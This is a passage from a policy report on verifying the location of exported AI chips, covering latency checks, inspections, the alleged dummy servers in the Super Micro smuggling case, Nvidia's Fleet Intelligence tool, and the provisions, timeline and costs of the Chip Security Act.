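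The main objection is that a false alarm would now stop someone's work. With the ten-day faults assumed earlier, about 36 honest sites a year would have a fault that outlasts a seven-day licence, and each would lose the use of 1,000 chips for several days. A 30-day licence would survive those faults but let a smuggled chip run for up to a month. Isolated networks would need some other way to renew their licences, which a smuggler might also try to use. Customers might avoid chips that a foreign government could switch off.

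The licence also has to resist tampering by an owner who controls the hardware. The chip would need to prevent the owner from altering its timekeeping or replacing its firmware. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that on-chip mechanisms secure enough to track chips remotely were at least two years away.

### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to verify where a chip is. A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind intermediaries, and brokers set up for smuggling would find the method difficult to evade. A sophisticated opponent can evade a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one can defeat a "low" method alone.

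| Method | Effectiveness | Access the owner has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Not invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Latency checks | High | Not invasive |

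The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than tests. Documents rank lowest because owners can forge them and they soon become hard to follow when chips are resold. Video ranks higher, but an owner could replace a live feed with an AI-generated one. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unpredictable, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

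The high rating for latency checks seems generous, since Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge the problems of dark fibre, compromised landmarks and chips in transit. A state-linked buyer could also keep its chips offline. The rating is easier to defend for a chip that is online and far from any country where it is prohibited, and whose owner has to explain any failure to respond.

The researchers don't expect any method to work alone. They would run latency checks continuously as a first line of detection, occasionally use video to confirm the results, and save on-site inspections for high-risk exports and unexplained anomalies. This order helps with false alarms. A verifier couldn't visit the owners of 1,999 flagged chips every day, but it could repeat the check automatically, ask for a video tour if the failures continued, and send an inspector to the few sites still in doubt. One visit could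 also resolve the flags for every chip at a site.

Inspections can also miss equipment, because inspectors go where the owner says it is. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centres to be hard to find too, so they propose tracking chips from the factory onwards.

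### The dummy servers

The Super Micro case suggests that even an inspector at the right address may be looking at the wrong machines. Most of what follows comes from the March 2026 indictment. One of the three accused, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, denies the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

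According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas where the official buyer in Southeast Asia was supposedly storing the servers. When Super Micro's auditors visited one rented warehouse in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly already gone to China. Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again for a Department of Commerce inspection that December. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker changing the labels and serial-number stickers before that inspection.

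*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how Super Micro's compliance team stopped some shipments and required audits as orders grew. Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, allegedly worked to get the shipments released. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-centre space for all its servers. If this is true, the documents, the auditor and the equipment in the warehouse all supported the same false account, so checking one against another would not have exposed it.

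A latency check might not have exposed it either. Servers in boxes don't answer challenges, so the buyer could have kept the real ones offline in China and claimed they were in storage. To test that claim, an inspector would have to choose some of the boxes, have the servers switched on and ask for a signed reply. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar procedure, in which inspectors first check serial numbers and then use attestation, which takes more time, to confirm a chip's identity while it is running. The inspectors would also examine the labels for tampering and check the staff they meet against a list submitted in advance.

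The inspector should also time the reply, in case a working replica is relaying the challenge to the real chip in China. A portable landmark connected directly to the server would reveal the extra delay, unless the warehouse was close to the border.

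## What has been built, tested and proposed in law

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some of its foreign customers would have to run software that reports where their chips are. Three days later, congressional negotiators won the last approval they needed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The Act would require some way of detecting whether AI chips sent abroad have been diverted, though not necessarily a timing check. Nvidia's software uses timing, but the company has not explained how it would deal with an owner who cheats.

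### Prototypes, Google's chips and commercial products

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says that working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. It makes this claim in one sentence, without naming the builder or giving any measured accuracy, so it is unclear how far away a smuggled chip could be and still pass. The earlier test on rented GPUs did produce distances, but only for the host computers, because the GPUs did not sign anything.

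The group also argues that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, so adding location software would take little technical change. This is plausible if the owner cooperates, but otherwise the GPU itself has to answer the timed challenge with a key the owner can't read, which needs new firmware.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips across all its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two unnamed sources in a Reuters report, who say the method is similar to a country-level location check but don't say how accurate it is. If they are right, location checks can work across a large fleet, but the conditions are much easier than in export control. Google owns the chips and runs the buildings, so it presumably also runs the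 landmarks and sees the results. Its likely opponents are thieves and dishonest employees, who don't control the whole site.

Companies that sell location checks to other industries also see a market in AI chips. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the principles simple and predicts that location verification would become the main way of monitoring chips under the Act. GeoComply has a commercial interest in that prediction. A product that works on ordinary devices would still have to be shown to work on a GPU in a data centre whose owner controls the host computer, the network and the building.

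### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software for operators to monitor their GPUs. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the tool estimates a chip's location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, and that it is about as accurate as an IP address lookup. Nvidia's servers therefore act as the landmarks. The comparison to IP lookup suggests that the tool produces a position estimate, not a distance bound. IP lookup is also a modest standard of accuracy, since Ye and colleagues found that 6% of the database locations they tested were physically impossible.

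The owner installs a program called an agent on the computers that host the GPUs. The agent sends data from the GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia manages (Nvidia, 2026). Operators use the service to spot overheating, faults, idle chips and inconsistent software. The tool became generally available in May 2026, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can audit it.

The operator sees the results on a dashboard. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the dashboard shows the whole fleet, each site and each machine, including each GPU's location. Accounts differ on what Nvidia sees. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell if its chips appear in forbidden regions, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

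Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to join.

On 30 November, Nvidia went further and announced that it will require some overseas AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, to use the tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. It said the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of the millions of AI chips in use,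 and about as many as the Center for a New American Security estimates smugglers took to China in 2024.

Nvidia did not say when the plan would start or how the tool would establish a chip's location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

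### Whether the tool would catch a dishonest owner

Nvidia has described Fleet Intelligence mainly as a tool for operators who want accurate information about their own machines, and its documentation introduces it as a way to monitor a fleet's inventory, integrity and health. Those operators have no reason to falsify the data, but a smuggler facing an audit does. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

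The agent runs on a computer the owner controls, so if the agent measures the delay, the owner can alter the software and clock that produce the result. If Nvidia's servers measure it, the owner can't shorten the recorded time, but another machine could reply in the GPU's place unless the timed reply depends on the GPU's own key.

Fleet Intelligence includes attestation, which, according to Nvidia's summary, uses a remote service and a set of reference values to verify integrity cryptographically. TecnoAndroid reports that this feature covers only the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Operators can also run the tool on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. Even on the newer chips, attestation is evidence of location only if the chip's key also secures the timed reply, and Nvidia didn't address this in its announcement.

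The owner also decides which machines get the agent. Jacobs thought the first version was unlikely to be effective against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. The new requirement removes that choice for some companies, but a chip that has gone to China can still stay offline. To notice that it is missing, Nvidia or the Commerce Department would have to compare the enrolled chips with records of what the customer bought.

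### What the Chip Security Act requires

The bill's original Senate text, introduced in May 2025, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require that covered chips have a location verification mechanism. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes this version as light regulation because it does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch.

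In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, the Republican leading the effort in the House, offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The details below come from his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and the final law may differ.

The Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether the product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names. The amendment allows several kinds:

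- periodic audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site
- periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable
- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden place.

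The Secretary can set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, the Secretary could require a timing check in Malaysia but accept annual audits in Norway, or require no timing checks anywhere. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the June text does not guarantee that.

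The June version of the bill gives the Secretary more discretion than the March version did. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it to the extent consistent with the recommendations that the Secretary sends to Congress, so cautious recommendations would produce a weak rule.

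The table gives the June deadlines. The dates assume, for illustration, that the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | The Secretary reports to Congress on which mechanisms to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | The Secretary publishes draft regulations |
| 1 year | 31 December 2027 | The final rule and the requirement are due |
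| 2 years | 31 December 2028 | The Secretary assesses stronger mechanisms, then repeats this each year for three years |
| 2 years after an assessment | End of 2030 for the first | The Secretary may require the stronger mechanisms |

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, considers these periods far too long, though they are upper limits and the Secretary could act sooner. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, which gives an owner time to move or replace equipment. This is a serious weakness given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

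The final rule may require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. In a timing check, a reply that is too slow or no reply at all would count as such a failure. Companies would get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before having to report the failure. The rule could also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the check.

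The Secretary could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and could require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips to supply this information. These records would serve as the registry that a verifier needs.

### What the bill leaves out

The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. A chip designer could still put a timing protocol into firmware. But the bill does not mandate a mobile-network radio inside the chip's package or hardware that better protects the key, so the check would be subject to any weaknesses in existing chips.

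Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are ordinary central processors, most network switch chips and products not meant for data centres. Manufacturers that only fabricate chips for other companies have no duties under the security requirements. The requirement seems to apply to chips already abroad only when someone re-exports them or transfers them within a country. However, the Secretary would have separate authority to check the location of exported chips.

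The Secretary could also waive any of the requirements, but would have to find that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that existing export powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips not subject to the rules. The Secretary would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

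### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not passed but was close to becoming law. Its supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate was still deadlocked over whether to begin debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November, the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

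Senator Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed very little and that the combined package would appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. The Secretary would then have to write the rules defining what check a chip in Singapore or Malaysia had to pass.

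### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia told him otherwise in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying, more guardedly, that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

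These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "feasible" can mean different things. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already estimates the country of a GPU whose owner cooperates. It is much harder to build a check that resists relays and copied keys, runs on several generations of chips and rarely rejects an honest owner's chip. It is unclear from Foster's account which of these Nvidia had in mind. The association is right that nobody has publicly shown that the harder kind of check works worldwide. But the June text lets the Secretary choose practical mechanisms, and audits are an established method.

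Trade associations have also asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A staged trial would avoid the problem. The Secretary could begin with newly exported chips in a few countries, measure how often chips in their declared locations fail the check, and have independent teams try to make the landmarks accept false locations. The power to set different rules by region would allow such a trial.

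Nvidia also questions whether smuggling is large enough to matter. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the company told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That covers only the known cases, and nobody can say how many others there are without reliable checks.

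Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The proposal revives his May 2025 plan for rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

### Backdoors, security and competitors

China's government worries that a tracking mechanism could give the United States control over chips in Chinese data centres. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for chip tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

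A location check doesn't need control over the chip, since the chip only has to answer short messages. Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU or change how it behaves. Its agent's code is public, which lets a suspicious buyer inspect the agent but also lets a dishonest one alter it. A check that resists tampering by the owner has to run in protected firmware, which a foreign buyer would find harder to inspect. Designers could publish the firmware's code, but buyers would still need a way to confirm that their chips were running it.

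Some American critics also worry that the mechanism could create security risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that companies would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal where sensitive government and military chips are, or give attackers a way to disable them. The criticism is partly about a section of the Senate bill that would have officials study ways to modify how chips function after sale. A simple timing check is much less dangerous, but any firmware that answers messages from outside gives attackers something new to probe. The June text exempts chips in the United States from the requirement and directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when considering stronger mechanisms.

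The competitive objection to the proposals is that foreign customers may buy other chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the proposals to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

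The satellite case shows that export rules can push customers towards other suppliers, but the comparison is loose because the 1998 law put a whole product under weapons rules, while the Chip Security Act would require evidence of where a chip went. The former congressman is also arguing against two other bills, which would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment far more directly. Huawei's growth in China is weak evidence of how buyers in permitted countries would react to a location check, and the waiver is partly meant for the case where those buyers turn to foreign chips.

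### What checks would cost

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that pings were the cheapest of the methods the bill allows, according to Infobae's summary of the MIT Technology Review article. The summary omits the figures behind this ranking. The result is plausible because one landmark can check thousands of chips automatically, while inspectors have to travel to each site.

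Brass and Aarne estimate that a basic worldwide system would cost under $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year if spread over a million chips.

A complete enforcement programme would cost more than either figure. Chip designers would have to write the firmware, test it on each generation of GPU and fix any flaws. Borders such as the one near Hanoi would need closer landmarks or trusted equipment on site. Officials would also have to investigate the chips that failed. In the earlier example of a million chips, 0.1% of honest checks failed, which produced about 365,000 false flags a year. Resolving them at $100 of staff time each would cost about $36 million a year, nearly three times the higher estimate for the landmarks. Automatic retests would lower that cost.

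The June text would require the Secretary to study the costs before choosing the first mechanisms. The later assessments would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the stronger methods on a large scale. For a timing check, that means estimating the cost of running a fast private link from a forbidden country to a site near a landmark, and of extracting keys from thousands of chips without ruining them.
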